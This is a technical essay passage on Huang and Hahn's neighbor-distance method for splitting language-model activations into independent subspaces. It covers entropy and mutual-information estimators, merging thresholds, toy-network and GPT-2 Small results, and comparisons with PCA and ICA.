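The connection to distances comes from an entropy estimator that Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger explain its derivation in *Estimating Mutual Information*. Entropy is the average of −log f, where f is the probability density, so we can estimate it by estimating log f at each data point and averaging. We don't know how much probability lies in the ball around xᵢ that just reaches its nearest neighbor, but the expected logarithm of that probability is ψ(1) − ψ(N) for any smooth distribution. Here N is the number of data points and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments.

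If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, the probability also equals the density times the ball's volume, which is c_d εᵢᵈ f(xᵢ). Here εᵢ is the ball's diameter, or twice the distance to the neighbor, and c_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of diameter 1. Equating the two expressions and averaging over the data gives

Ĥ = ψ(N) − ψ(1) + log c_d + (d/N) Σᵢ log εᵢ.

Only the last term depends on where the points are. Shorter neighbor distances therefore mean lower estimated entropy.

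The assumption of constant density is reasonable when neighbors are close, as they are in a few dimensions with many samples. But if 409,600 points are spread evenly over a 32-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that contains one point on average has sides 0.67 times as long as the whole cube's. The nearest neighbor is then far away, and the density can change a great deal between the two points.

Increasing the pool from 2¹⁴ to 25 × 2¹⁴ candidates shortens the distances by only about 10% if the points fill all 32 dimensions, but by almost half if they lie near a five-dimensional surface. Large pools are therefore most useful when the activations in each subspace occupy far fewer dimensions than its block has.

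### A worked example with two uniform variables

Let x and y be independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Both variables and their joint distribution have entropy 0, so the total correlation is 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, one of which is (x + y)/√2. Each new coordinate has a triangular density over an interval of length √2.

The sum x + y has an entropy of 0.5 nats. Dividing by √2 subtracts half the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.347, which leaves 0.153. Both coordinates now have this entropy, while the entropy of the pair is still 0, so the total correlation has risen to 0.307.

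The neighbor distances rise as well. Where the density is f, neighboring points are about 1/(Nf) apart, and the closer of a point's two neighbors is about 1/(2Nf) away. To average this distance over all points, we weight it by f, which cancels and leaves L/(2N), where L is the length of the interval. Before the rotation, both intervals have length 1, so the two mean distances add up to 1/N. Afterward, both have length √2, and the sum is about 1.41/N.

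| Rotation | Entropy of each coordinate | Total correlation | Summed mean neighbor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 1.00/N |
| 15° | 0.099 | 0.199 | 1.22/N |
| 30° | 0.145 | 0.290 | 1.37/N |
| 45° | 0.153 | 0.307 | 1.41/N |

Both measures are lowest at the correct rotation and rise steadily up to 45 degrees, so reducing either one leads back to the original axes. But they measure different things. In one dimension, the mean neighbor distance depends only on the length of the interval, not on how the points are distributed along it.

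### Why the loss does not equal total correlation

The published loss differs from the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimate in two ways. It averages the distances rather than their logarithms, and it doesn't multiply the average by the dimension of the block.

Pál, Póczos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs*, work out what such averages estimate. As N grows, the mean neighbor distance in d dimensions approaches

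γ N^(−1/d) ∫ f^(1−1/d),

where γ is a constant that depends on d. The integral is closely related to Rényi entropy, a family of measures of spread with a parameter α called the order:

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log ∫ f^α

As α approaches 1, H_α becomes the ordinary entropy. In a block of dimension dₛ, the mean neighbor distance corresponds to α = 1 − 1/dₛ and equals γ N^(−1/dₛ) exp(H_α/dₛ). In one dimension, α is 0 and H₀ is the logarithm of the interval's length, as in the example above. In a block of 32 dimensions, α is about 0.97, so the difference between Rényi and ordinary entropy is probably minor in language models.

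The exponential matters more, because total correlation adds up the entropies of the blocks, while the loss adds up exponentials of them. If one block's entropy falls by a small amount, the loss falls by that amount times the block's mean neighbor distance, divided by its dimension, so blocks whose points lie far apart affect the loss more.

We can calculate an example of this, which Huang and Hahn do not give. Take four independent Gaussian variables with standard deviations 4, 4, 1 and 1, and divide them between two planes. In a plane with standard deviations a and b, the mean neighbor distance is proportional to √(ab). Grouping 4 with 4 and 1 with 1 gives a loss proportional to 4 + 1 = 5. Grouping each 4 with a 1 gives 2 + 2 = 4. The total correlation is zero in both cases, but the loss is 20% lower for the second grouping. If we added the logarithms of the mean distances instead, the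 two groupings would tie, because log 4 + log 1 = log 2 + log 2.

In this example the preference is harmless, because no test of independence could distinguish the groupings. But a difference in scale can also outweigh real dependence. Suppose A is a random point in a disc of radius 4, and B is an independent random point in a disc of radius 1. The two coordinates of a point in a disc depend on each other, because a large horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one to a small range. The correct partition therefore puts both coordinates of A in one plane and both coordinates of B in the other.

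The limiting formula gives this partition a loss proportional to 8.86. If each plane contains one coordinate of A and one of B, the loss is proportional to 7.78, although the total correlation is now 0.29 nats. Minimizing the loss would therefore lead away from the correct partition. With two discs, this happens whenever one is more than about 2.4 times as wide as the other.

How much this affects real models is unclear. In Huang and Hahn's best partition of one layer of GPT-2 Small, the subspace with the most variance per dimension has about 16 times as much as the one with the least, which is a fourfold difference in typical spread. This is only a rough guide, because a few extreme activations can inflate the variance without changing most neighbor distances, but differences in scale clearly exist. Whitening the data first would remove them, and Faivishevsky and Goldberger assume whitened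 data, but whitening also changes which subspaces are perpendicular.

### Adding the logarithm back

Taking logarithms and weighting each block by its dimension would remove the dependence on scale without whitening. Huang and Hahn report that the logarithm did not help in their preliminary experiments, and that neither the logarithm nor squaring the distance improved the results in the toy networks, but they give no figures for these comparisons. The estimator in their paper also leaves out the factor d. This makes no difference while all blocks are the same size, but after merging it would give the larger blocks too little weight.

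One possible reason for the failure is that the logarithm is very sensitive to tiny distances. The gradient of log ε is proportional to 1/ε, so a few pairs of almost identical activations could dominate a training step. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses the same family of estimators, warns that duplicate data points have a neighbor distance of zero and drive the entropy estimate to minus infinity.

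Language models produce exact duplicate activations. In GPT-2, an activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so two texts that start with the same words have identical activations on those words. Averaging plain distances avoids the problem with duplicates, because a zero distance adds nothing to the loss.

Feature groups cause a related problem for the theory. In the rock-paper-scissors example with varying strengths, all points in the hand's plane lie on three lines. They have no density in the plane, so the entropies of that block and of the whole space are both minus infinity, and the formula for total correlation is undefined.

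Neighbor distances still distinguish the right split from the wrong one. On a line, the mean distance to the nearest neighbor shrinks like 1/N. Under the wrong split into xz and y, the points fill areas of the xz plane, and their mean distance shrinks only like 1/√N. With 10,000 points, the two distances are roughly 1/10,000 and 1/100. The feature-group argument therefore still applies where the entropy argument breaks down, and the entropy argument covers smooth distributions without feature groups.

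The theoretical guarantees are also weak in high dimensions. Pál and colleagues proved a bound on the error of their entropy estimate for smooth densities on a bounded region. For plain distances in 32 dimensions, using 25 times as many samples lowers the bound by only about 5%. In their experiments, with up to 20 dimensions, the errors in estimating mutual information shrank faster than the corresponding bound.

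The best evidence that the loss reduces dependence in practice is a direct measurement by Huang and Hahn. After training, they estimated the mutual information between every pair of subspaces and compared it with the values for same-sized blocks of the unrotated space. The learned subspaces shared much less information in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, although many of the unrotated blocks in the Qwen model were already close to independent.

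However, pairwise measurements can miss some dependence. Suppose two fair coins are independent and a third shows heads exactly when the first two agree. The mutual information between any two coins is zero, but the total correlation of the three is 0.69 nats because any two determine the third.

### Earlier methods based on neighbor distances

Twenty years before NDM, Póczos and Lőrincz used neighbor distances to find independent subspaces. In *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances* (2005), they estimated the entropies of multidimensional blocks from the distances between each sample and its k nearest neighbors, and tested two variants in numerical simulations. In *Independent Subspace Analysis Using Geodesic Spanning Trees* (2005), they presented a related method that uses trees connecting the sample points. Huang and Hahn do not cite this work, although they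 look for the same kind of decomposition and use the same entropy estimator to explain why their loss works.

The later paper by Pál and colleagues includes an example with a known answer. They drew 2,000 points from each of six independent sources, each a three-dimensional wireframe shape, and mixed all 18 coordinates with an unknown matrix. They ran an ordinary ICA algorithm, which returned 18 separate coordinates, and then searched for the way to divide these into six groups that made the coordinates within each group most dependent on one another. This recovered the six original subspaces.

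Their procedure uses ICA to fix all the axes and neighbor distances only to decide which axes belong together, whereas NDM uses neighbor distances to determine the rotation itself. NDM therefore doesn't rely on ICA, which sometimes failed on multidimensional sources in Theis's simulations, but it has to search a very large space of rotations by gradient descent.

Faivishevsky and Goldberger had also learned a rotation by gradient descent, but only for one-dimensional sources. They avoided a nearest-neighbor objective because its slope jumps when a change in the rotation makes a different point the nearest neighbor. Instead, they averaged the entropy estimate over every k, from the nearest point to the farthest. This turns the objective into a sum of the logarithms of all pairwise distances, which is much smoother.

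In the paper's tests, the method needed at most 20 evaluations of the objective to find the rotation. Two competing methods based on nearby points searched a grid of angles and needed 150. The test problems had only two to four dimensions and 1,000 samples. The computation needed to compare all pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so it would be large for hundreds of thousands of activations.

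NDM leaves the jumps in place. Its gradient is correct for very small changes in R, except when two candidates are equally close, but it does not account for candidates that would become nearest after a larger rotation. Each step uses new queries, which may average out some of the irregularity. Huang and Hahn call this an atypical optimization problem that needs more study.

### How well training separates the toy groups

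The toy networks from earlier allow a direct test because their true feature directions are known. Multiplying R by the network's weight matrix W shows which subspaces each feature has a component in. If a subspace is pure, only features from one group have nonzero entries in its rows of RW.

In the main example, a network stores two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions. Huang and Hahn divided this space into six two-dimensional blocks and trained R for 60,000 steps before allowing any merging. By then, each block depended on only one group. In another network, which stores groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features in 12 dimensions, one block at first mixed all four groups. It depended on two of them after 3,000 steps, and on only one before merging began. Minimizing neighbor distances was enough to separate the groups, so the later merging only had to join blocks that depended on the same group.

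The distances fell as the blocks became purer. Huang and Hahn measured them with two search numbers:

| Network | Training steps | Mean distance, search number 4 | Mean distance, search number 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 20 features | 3,000 | 0.212 | 0.011 |
| 20 + 20 features | 60,000 | 0.194 | 0.004 |
| 5 + 15 + 5 + 15 features | 3,000 | 0.340 | 0.016 |
| 5 + 15 + 5 + 15 features | 60,000 | 0.322 | 0.004 |

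Huang and Hahn found that training on toy networks worked better with a small search number, even though a large one distinguishes mixed blocks from pure ones more clearly. With a search number of 1,024, the mixed blocks have distances about three to four times as large as the pure ones, while with 4 the difference is less than 10%. They trained with 4 and called a small number "crucial", but could not explain why it helped.

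The search number includes the query itself, so each query has only three candidates. In the main example, a given feature is active in a candidate with probability 0.75 × 1/20, or 3.75%. For any feature active in the query, the chance that at least one candidate shares it is therefore only about 11%. This is too low for the usual explanation, that a query finds a close neighbor with the same active feature, to hold in most cases. Training must rely on some broader regularity in the distances.

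When the rotation got stuck with a mixed subspace, as described earlier, the overall loss usually stayed high, and changing the optimizer settings did not seem to help either. Huang and Hahn therefore applied their random re-mixing every 3,000 steps during the first 60,000:

1. Find the subspace with the largest mean neighbor distance, using a search number of 1,024, which identifies mixed subspaces more accurately.
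2. Choose a partner at random. Subspaces that share more information with the first one and have larger neighbor distances themselves are more likely to be chosen.
3. Multiply the rows of R for these two subspaces by a random orthogonal matrix. This scrambles the two subspaces together and leaves all the others unchanged.
4. Reset the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients and continue training.

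R remains orthogonal throughout. If the two subspaces mix the same two groups, the new random start gives training another chance to separate them. This lowered the final loss and produced purer subspaces, but it worked less well in larger networks. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and with 400 features in 64 dimensions, some blocks were still mixed after 60,000 steps. Huang and Hahn attribute most of the remaining errors in these partitions to failures in learning the rotation, and consider the loss well matched to the goal.

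For language models, Huang and Hahn dropped the random re-mixing because it did not help in preliminary experiments. They also found that larger search numbers generally gave better results there, unlike in the toy networks. GPT-2 Small has 12 times as many dimensions as the largest toy network, and local minima had already become a bigger problem as the toy networks grew. A mixed subspace is also much harder to recognize in a language model because nobody knows the correct partition. If a subspace in GPT-2 seems to encode two unrelated things, the model may store them together, or the training of the rotation may have stopped at a local minimum. Huang and Hahn list insufficient training of R as one possible reason they could not interpret some of the small subspaces.

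## Choosing how many subspaces and how large

The number and sizes of the subspaces must be chosen before training the rotation, and a poor choice can produce a bad partition even when training succeeds. If a variable takes up ten dimensions and every subspace has six, no rotation can fit it into one subspace. NDM therefore starts with many small subspaces of equal size and merges those that still share a lot of information after training.

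### Why training cannot set the block sizes

Gradient descent changes numbers slightly and follows the slope of the loss, but block sizes are whole numbers, so there is no slope to follow. Twelve dimensions, for example, can form blocks of 6 and 6 or of 7 and 5, but nothing in between. Trying every configuration isn't practical either. GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions can be divided into blocks in more than 10²⁷ ways. If every size has to be a multiple of 32, 1,575 ways remain, and testing them all at two GPU hours each would take about 3,000 GPU hours for a single site.

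Even with unlimited computing power, we could not use the neighbor-distance loss to choose the best configuration, because its values aren't comparable between configurations. In the earlier example of a disc of radius 4, the two coordinates belong in one block. For 10,000 random points in that disc, the mean distance to the nearest neighbor is about 0.035 in the plane but only 0.0004 along each axis. Wrongly splitting the disc into two one-dimensional blocks would make the loss 44 times lower.

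In very large blocks, the bias reverses and favors merging. With so many dimensions, all points lie about equally far apart. Merging two similar blocks then gives distances about 1.4 times as long as those in one block, while keeping them separate adds the two blocks' distances, for a total about twice as long. Merging therefore lowers the loss even if the blocks are independent.

Total correlation has a simpler problem, which follows from a rule that Kraskov, Stögbauer and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Clustering Based on Mutual Information*, use to group variables. For three blocks X, Y and Z,

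C(X, Y, Z) = I(X, Y) + I((X, Y), Z),

where C is the total correlation and I is mutual information. Merging X and Y removes the first term, so every merge lowers the total correlation or leaves it unchanged, and a single block containing the whole space always scores zero. Somebody has to decide how much dependence between blocks is acceptable.

### The merging rule

Huang and Hahn make that decision with a threshold. The procedure is:

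1. Divide the space into S blocks of the unit size and train R for a while without merging.
2. Estimate the mutual information between every pair of blocks, and divide it by the sum of their two dimensions.
3. List the pairs above the threshold, highest first. Go down the list and merge each pair, skipping any pair with a block that has already merged in this round. Merge at most S/8 pairs.
4. Reset the optimizer's memory, train R for a fixed number of steps (the merging interval), and return to step 2.
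5. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold or training reaches its step limit.

A merge changes the loss, because an activation's nearest neighbor must now be close to it in both former blocks. The numbers in R stay the same, although its rows may change order. The limit of S/8 keeps the merging gradual. With 24 blocks, at most three pairs merge in the first round, and R can adapt before the next one.

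Blocks never split again. Later training can still change which directions a merged block contains, but it cannot make the block smaller.

### Estimating mutual information between subspaces

Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), so we could estimate the three entropies separately from neighbor distances. However, neighbors lie farther apart in the joint space than in either subspace, so the three estimates would have different errors, which would probably not cancel. The Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger (KSG) estimator reduces this problem by using the same distance for all three. As Kraskov and colleagues describe it, the method takes each activation in turn and finds its k-th nearest neighbor in the joint space, where the distance between two activations is the larger of their distances in X and in Y. It then counts the activations that are closer than this in X, whatever their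 distance in Y, and does the same for Y. With N activations and counts n_x and n_y, the estimate is

I(X, Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩,

where ψ is again the digamma function and the angle brackets stand for the average over all activations.

Suppose we have 10,000 activations and use k = 1. If X and Y are independent, most activations that are close in X are far apart in Y, so the joint neighbor is distant and both counts are large. Counts of about 75 give an estimate near zero. If X and Y are dependent, activations that are close in X tend to be close in Y too, so the joint neighbor is nearer and both counts are smaller. Counts of 25 give an estimate of about 2.2 nats.

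Because the joint distance is the larger of two distances, a subspace with much larger activations would determine nearly every joint distance. Huang and Hahn therefore first divide each subspace activation by the square root of the subspace's total variance. This doesn't change the true mutual information, but it reduces the error of the estimate.

The estimator is most reliable when the variables are independent. In every test by Kraskov and colleagues, its estimate for independent variables was zero apart from random fluctuations, whatever their distribution or dimension, although the researchers could not prove that this always holds. The method should therefore rarely merge independent subspaces by mistake.

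Strong dependence is harder to measure. *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* (2026) reports tests with 8,000 samples in which the true mutual information was 0.86 bits below the highest value the estimator can return. The estimates averaged 0.41 bits too low for one-dimensional variables, 1.05 bits too low for two dimensions and 2.40 bits too low for four. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), the true value was 4 bits, but the estimates ranged from 1 to 2.8 bits depending on k, and extrapolating to unlimited data did not correct them.

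In language models, NDM applies the estimator to subspaces of 32 dimensions or more. Huang and Hahn use the first of the estimator's two published versions, but Kraskov and colleagues prefer the second in very high dimensions, where the first has larger systematic errors. The estimates for language models are therefore probably too low, so NDM is more likely to miss a merge than to make a false one. The estimates may still rank pairs of equal size correctly, but they are less reliable for comparing a pair of small subspaces with a pair of large ones.

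### Dividing by the dimensions

Two large subspaces can share more information than two small ones because they contain more. Without a correction, the largest subspaces would tend to merge first and keep growing. Huang and Hahn correct for this by estimating what fraction of the two subspaces' entropy is shared, using the number of dimensions as "a very rough estimate of entropy".

Kraskov and colleagues derive the same division in their clustering paper. They point out that a thousand shared bits is a lot for two objects of a thousand bits each, but very little for two objects of a million bits each. They therefore divide the mutual information by the joint entropy, giving I(X, Y)/H(X, Y). For continuous variables, this entropy depends on how precisely we record them. If we round every coordinate to steps of size Δ, the joint entropy approaches (m_x + m_y) log(1/Δ) as Δ shrinks, where m_x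 and m_y are the dimensions of X and Y. The factor log(1/Δ) is the same for every pair, so we can drop it and use I(X, Y)/(m_x + m_y).

This argument treats all dimensions as equally informative, which is true only in the limit of perfect precision. At any realistic precision, a coordinate that barely varies carries little information. The activations in a 32-dimensional block may lie close to a surface with only a few dimensions, but the division still counts all 32.

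To show how demanding the rule is, the table converts a threshold of 0.04, which Huang and Hahn settled on for GPT-2 Small, back into mutual information. We assume natural logarithms, as in the formula above.

| Sizes of the two blocks | Mutual information needed to merge | Equivalent to sharing a variable with |
|---|---|---|
| 32 + 32 | 2.56 nats | 13 equally likely values |
| 64 + 64 | 5.12 nats | 167 equally likely values |
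| 128 + 128 | 10.24 nats | 28,000 equally likely values |

A yes-or-no variable carries at most 0.69 nats. If two 32-dimensional blocks both encoded it perfectly and shared nothing else, their score would be 0.011. That is below every threshold Huang and Hahn tried for GPT-2 Small, so NDM could leave the variable spread over both blocks.

The estimator itself can prevent large blocks from merging. Neither count can be smaller than k − 1, so the estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k). With 10,000 activations and k = 3, the maximum is 8.3 nats. At a threshold of 0.04, two blocks with more than 207 dimensions in total could never merge, however dependent they were. Huang and Hahn don't state what k or how many activations they used for these estimates, so it is unclear whether this limit affected their results, for example by keeping apart the two 128-dimensional subspaces in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small.

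Dividing by dimension has also failed elsewhere. *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information for the hierarchical clustering* (Marrelec, Messé and Bellec, 2015) used it to group 82 brain regions by their activity in scans of 19 people. The resulting clusters were very large and did not match what neuroscientists know about brain networks. The paper's Gaussian formula tends to overestimate mutual information in large clusters, whereas KSG tends to underestimate it, so NDM may not have the same problem.

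As an alternative, Marrelec and colleagues compared two statistical models, one in which the two groups are independent and one in which they may be correlated. For large samples, the score is approximately

N · I(X, Y) − (m_x m_y / 2) log N,

and two groups merge only if it is positive. This gives a stopping rule with no threshold to tune. In simulations with up to 40 variables, the new measures recovered the true groups better than mutual information did, with or without the division.

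The rule is derived for Gaussian variables, but it would be a poor fit for language models even without that restriction. It merges two blocks whenever there is convincing evidence of any dependence between them, and no statistical test can determine how much dependence to tolerate. With 10,000 samples, two 32-dimensional blocks would merge if they shared more than 0.47 nats, and with a million samples, 0.007 nats would be enough. Activations are easy to collect, and most variables in a language model are probably at least slightly correlated, so with enough data nearly everything would end up in one block.

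### Final configurations in the toy networks

The toy networks show how the merging rule works when the correct subspaces are known. Huang and Hahn used two-dimensional units and a threshold of 0.04 for all four networks, and merged blocks every 3,000 steps after the first 60,000.

For the network with groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, merging started from six pure blocks, so some groups were split across blocks. The normalized mutual information was 0.55 between blocks 1 and 5, 0.49 between blocks 2 and 6, and below 0.03 for every other pair. Merging the pairs above the threshold therefore joined exactly the two pairs that belonged together and left blocks 3 and 4 unchanged, which gave the correct sizes of 4, 4, 2 and 2. Any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have selected the same pairs.

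| Features | Dimensions | Correct result | Final block sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 20 | 12 | 2 equal blocks | 6, 6 |
| 5 + 15 + 5 + 15 | 12 | 4 blocks | 4, 4, 2, 2 |
| 80 + 80 | 32 | 2 equal blocks | 18, 14 |
| 40 + 80 + 120 + 160 | 64 | 4 blocks | 18, 16, 16, 12, 2 |

NDM came close on the two larger networks. In the third, it found the right number of subspaces but gave one of two equally large groups four more dimensions than the other. In the fourth, it returned five subspaces for four groups because one of the original two-dimensional units never merged with another. Huang and Hahn attribute most of these errors to the mixed units described earlier, not to the mutual information estimates, which they consider generally accurate. That seems plausible for two-dimensional units, but it doesn't show that the estimates are equally accurate in 32 dimensions.

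### How the threshold sets the count in GPT-2 Small

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn started from 24 units of 32 dimensions each and tried four thresholds and two merging intervals. The table shows the number of subspaces found with the largest search number in layers 4, 6, 8 and 9, in that order.

| Threshold | Merging every 4,000 steps | Merging every 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
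| 0.03 | 7, 9, 8, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 10 |
| 0.04 | 10, 10, 12, 13 | 11, 11, 12, 13 |
| 0.05 | 10, 13, 15, 16 | 12, 15, 14, 15 |

A higher threshold allows fewer merges, so it leaves more subspaces. With the longer interval, raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.05 increases the count from 9 per layer to between 12 and 15. With the shorter interval, the same change at least doubles the count in every layer. Across all the search settings tried, the counts range from 5 to 19.

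The row of nines probably comes from the limit of 100,000 training steps rather than from agreement between layers. With the longer interval, merging can begin at step 24,000 and happen every 8,000 steps after that, which allows ten rounds. If we round S/8 down but always allow at least one merge, the number of blocks goes 24, 21, 19, 17, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9, so nine is the lowest count a run can reach. At a threshold of 0.02, all four layers ended at nine with all three search numbers, so training seems to have stopped while there were still pairs to merge.

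The shorter interval allows 23 rounds, enough to merge the whole space into one block, so its counts of 5 and 6 reflect the threshold. The step limit therefore explains most of the jump from 5 or 6 subspaces to 9, which earlier suggested that repeated runs might disagree. At 0.04, where training usually stopped by itself, the interval made little difference.

Huang and Hahn chose 0.04 with the longer interval because it scored highest, just ahead of 0.05, in tests of whether the model uses the subspaces. At this setting, layer 4 has two subspaces of 128 dimensions, two of 96, three of 64 and four of 32. Layer 9 has one of 128, two of 96, four of 64 and six of 32.

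### What the unit size rules out

The unit size is the size of the smallest subspace NDM can return, and every other size is a multiple of it. Huang and Hahn normally set it to half the dimension of an attention head, except for Gemma-2-2B, whose heads have 256 dimensions.

| Model | Dimensions | Unit size | Units at the start | Thresholds tried | Threshold chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 32 | 24 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.04 |
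| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 64 | 24 | 0.015 to 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 72 | 32 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.01 |

The chosen threshold falls as the units get larger. For a pair of starting units, the thresholds of 0.04 in GPT-2 Small and 0.02 in Qwen2.5-1.5B both equal 2.56 nats before dividing by dimension. If dividing by dimension fully corrected for size, we might expect the same threshold to work for both models. With only two models and a few candidate values, though, the match could easily be a coincidence. For Gemma-2-2B, the best threshold was the lowest tried, and a lower one might have done better.

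Large units make it impossible to isolate variables that need only a few dimensions. Huang and Hahn give the example of sentiment, which takes only a few values and so probably occupies a tiny subspace. Three values, such as positive, negative and neutral, fit into two dimensions, but the block that contains them in GPT-2 Small has at least 30 other dimensions, which must hold something else or nothing useful. Changing the merging threshold can't fix this, because merging only makes blocks larger.

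Fixed-size units are also a problem for larger variables whose size is not a multiple of the unit size. Suppose two independent groups occupy five dimensions each in a ten-dimensional space, and each unit has two dimensions. Each group can fill two units, but the fifth unit has to take the remaining dimension from each group. That unit shares information with both groups, so the merging rule may join all five units into a single ten-dimensional block. The toy network with two groups of 20 features avoided this because it had two spare dimensions, so each group could fill three whole units.

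Smaller units would reduce both problems, and the estimator would be more accurate in fewer dimensions. But there would be more pairs to measure, more rounds of merging and more chances for R to get stuck. With eight-dimensional units, GPT-2 Small would start with 96 blocks and 4,560 pairs instead of 24 blocks and 276 pairs. Huang and Hahn consider unit size very important but didn't test it extensively, because they didn't have enough compute to try so many combinations.

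### Splitting the space instead of merging blocks

The splitting variant of NDM works in the opposite direction, starting with the whole space and dividing it in two. Huang and Hahn try a few pairs of sizes, such as 25 and 75, 50 and 50, and 75 and 25 for a 100-dimensional space. They train a separate rotation for each pair and keep the split whose two parts have the lowest normalized mutual information.

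They then try to split each part in the same way, with rotations that act only inside that part. A part of 75 dimensions could split into 18 and 57, 36 and 39, or 54 and 21. If no option brings the mutual information below the threshold, the part stays whole. The process ends when no part can be split further or after a set number of rounds.

The result is a tree, with coarse subspaces near the top and finer ones below, which suits information that has several levels. Huang and Hahn suggest that a model might first separate the current token from its position, which are nearly independent. The token part could then split into the token itself and the knowledge the model has retrieved about it, which depend on each other more strongly. A single threshold must either keep these two together or separate them, while a tree can show both levels. NDM's merges also form a tree of sorts, but R keeps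 changing after each merge, so only the final level describes a partition that NDM trained.

Splitting takes more compute because most of the trained rotations are discarded. With three options per part and four rounds, it can take up to 45 training runs, although the later runs involve smaller spaces.

Huang and Hahn give detailed results for only one trial of splitting, which used layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, with three options per part, four rounds and 40,000 training steps in total. It produced 12 subspaces with between 12 and 162 dimensions. The two smallest, with 12 and 18 dimensions, are smaller than any that standard NDM could return for this model. In their preliminary tests, splitting gave no better results than merging and took longer. However, one trial with half as many steps as the best merging runs and a smaller search number is too little evidence to reject splitting.

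Splitting doesn't let the data determine the sizes freely either, because the list of allowed cuts limits them much as the unit size does in merging. We could get all 12 sizes in the trial by repeatedly cutting 768 dimensions into halves, or into a quarter and three quarters.

### How much the count says about the model

The absolute number of subspaces depends mostly on the merging threshold. In the toy network with four groups, the exact threshold hardly mattered, because there was a wide gap in dependence between pairs of subspaces that belonged together and pairs that did not. In GPT-2 Small, with the shorter merging interval, the count rises in almost every layer each time the threshold goes up. A similar gap within the range that Huang and Hahn tried would have kept the count the same across several thresholds, so there seem to be pairs at every level of dependence.

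Learning the rotation needs no labels, but Huang and Hahn chose the number of subspaces using existing knowledge of what some of them should contain. They picked their threshold for GPT-2 Small with tests based on mechanisms that other researchers had already found in the model. Kraskov and colleagues faced a similar choice in the clustering paper, where they grouped signals by mutual information to separate a pregnant woman's heartbeat from her fetus's in an electrocardiogram. They built a complete tree from 24 signals and chose the level that separated mother from fetus, which they could do because they knew there were two hearts.

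Comparisons at a fixed setting are more informative. Layer 9 had more subspaces than layer 4 in all 12 combinations of search number and merging interval at thresholds of 0.04 and 0.05, usually by two to five. This suggests that strong dependence between parts of the residual stream is less common in the later layer. The estimator could also produce this difference if it underestimated dependence more in layer 9, which Huang and Hahn did not check.

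## Other label-free ways to obtain a partition

NDM gets its rotation and block sizes from distances between neighboring activations. Other methods use different statistics of the same unlabeled activations, and some need far less computation.

### Principal components cut into blocks

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, which are mutually perpendicular, and sorts them by the variance of the activations along each one. If we use the sorted eigenvectors as the rows of R and cut the coordinates into blocks, we get an orthogonal partition of the raw space. For any k, no k-dimensional subspace captures more variance than the span of the first k eigenvectors.

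PCA also makes all the coordinates uncorrelated. If the activations were Gaussian, uncorrelated coordinates would be independent, and any way of grouping them would give independent blocks. For other distributions, uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other. Suppose a point (x, y) is equally likely to be anywhere on the unit circle. For any x, the positive and negative values of y are equally likely and cancel out, so the correlation is zero. But if x is 0.6, y must be 0.8 or −0.8. The dependence shows up only in higher powers. Since x² + y² = 1, x² and y² have a correlation of −1.

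PCA therefore cannot detect that x and y belong in one block, and sorting by variance can separate them. Suppose we stretch the circle into an ellipse with x = 3 cos θ and y = sin θ, and add an independent variable z with variance 2. The variances of x, z and y are 4.5, 2 and 0.5, so PCA orders them x, z, y. Cutting this order into a block of two and a block of one gives either {x, z} and {y} or {x} and {z, y}, and both separate x from y. With enough data, NDM's loss is lower for the correct split, because the points lie on a curve in the xy plane but fill an area in the other two planes.

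PCA doesn't determine the block sizes. When Huang and Hahn used it as a baseline for GPT-2 Small, they used the sizes that NDM had found. They tried giving the highest-variance directions to the largest blocks, then to the smallest, and both versions did much worse than NDM in tests of whether the model uses the subspaces. PCA is a useful baseline because it is fast and has nothing to tune except the block sizes. It can also remove directions with almost no variance before a slower method runs.

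### Independent components, then grouping

Unlike PCA, ICA responds to dependence beyond correlation. After whitening, it searches for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the entropies of the individual coordinates. We can then group the coordinates that still depend on each other into subspaces, as Pál and colleagues did with their wireframe shapes. ICA assumes that every source is one-dimensional, so it isn't obvious that this should work.

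Cardoso conjectured in 1998 that it does. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved it for certain kinds of sources. Let u₁, …, u_m be the coordinates of one whitened source. The theorem requires that

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_m u_m) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_m²H(u_m)

for all weights w₁, …, w_m whose squares add up to 1. In other words, no mixture of the source's coordinates may have less entropy than the weighted average of the coordinates themselves. If every source satisfies this for some choice of perpendicular axes, the ICA solution is also an ISA solution, apart from the order of the coordinates. Only the grouping remains to be done.

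In the proof, any coordinate that ICA could produce is a weighted sum of the coordinates of all sources. The condition bounds the entropy for mixing within a source, and because the sources are independent, the entropy power inequality gives the same kind of bound for mixing between sources. Adding these bounds over all coordinates of a rotation shows that the total entropy is never lower than that of the original source coordinates.

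The original coordinates therefore reach the minimum, but the proof doesn't exclude other rotations that reach it, so the method still needs the usual limit on Gaussian sources. An ICA algorithm can also stop before reaching the minimum.

Szabó and colleagues proved that three kinds of sources meet the condition:

- Elliptically symmetric sources of any dimension, whose density is constant on ellipses or ellipsoids.
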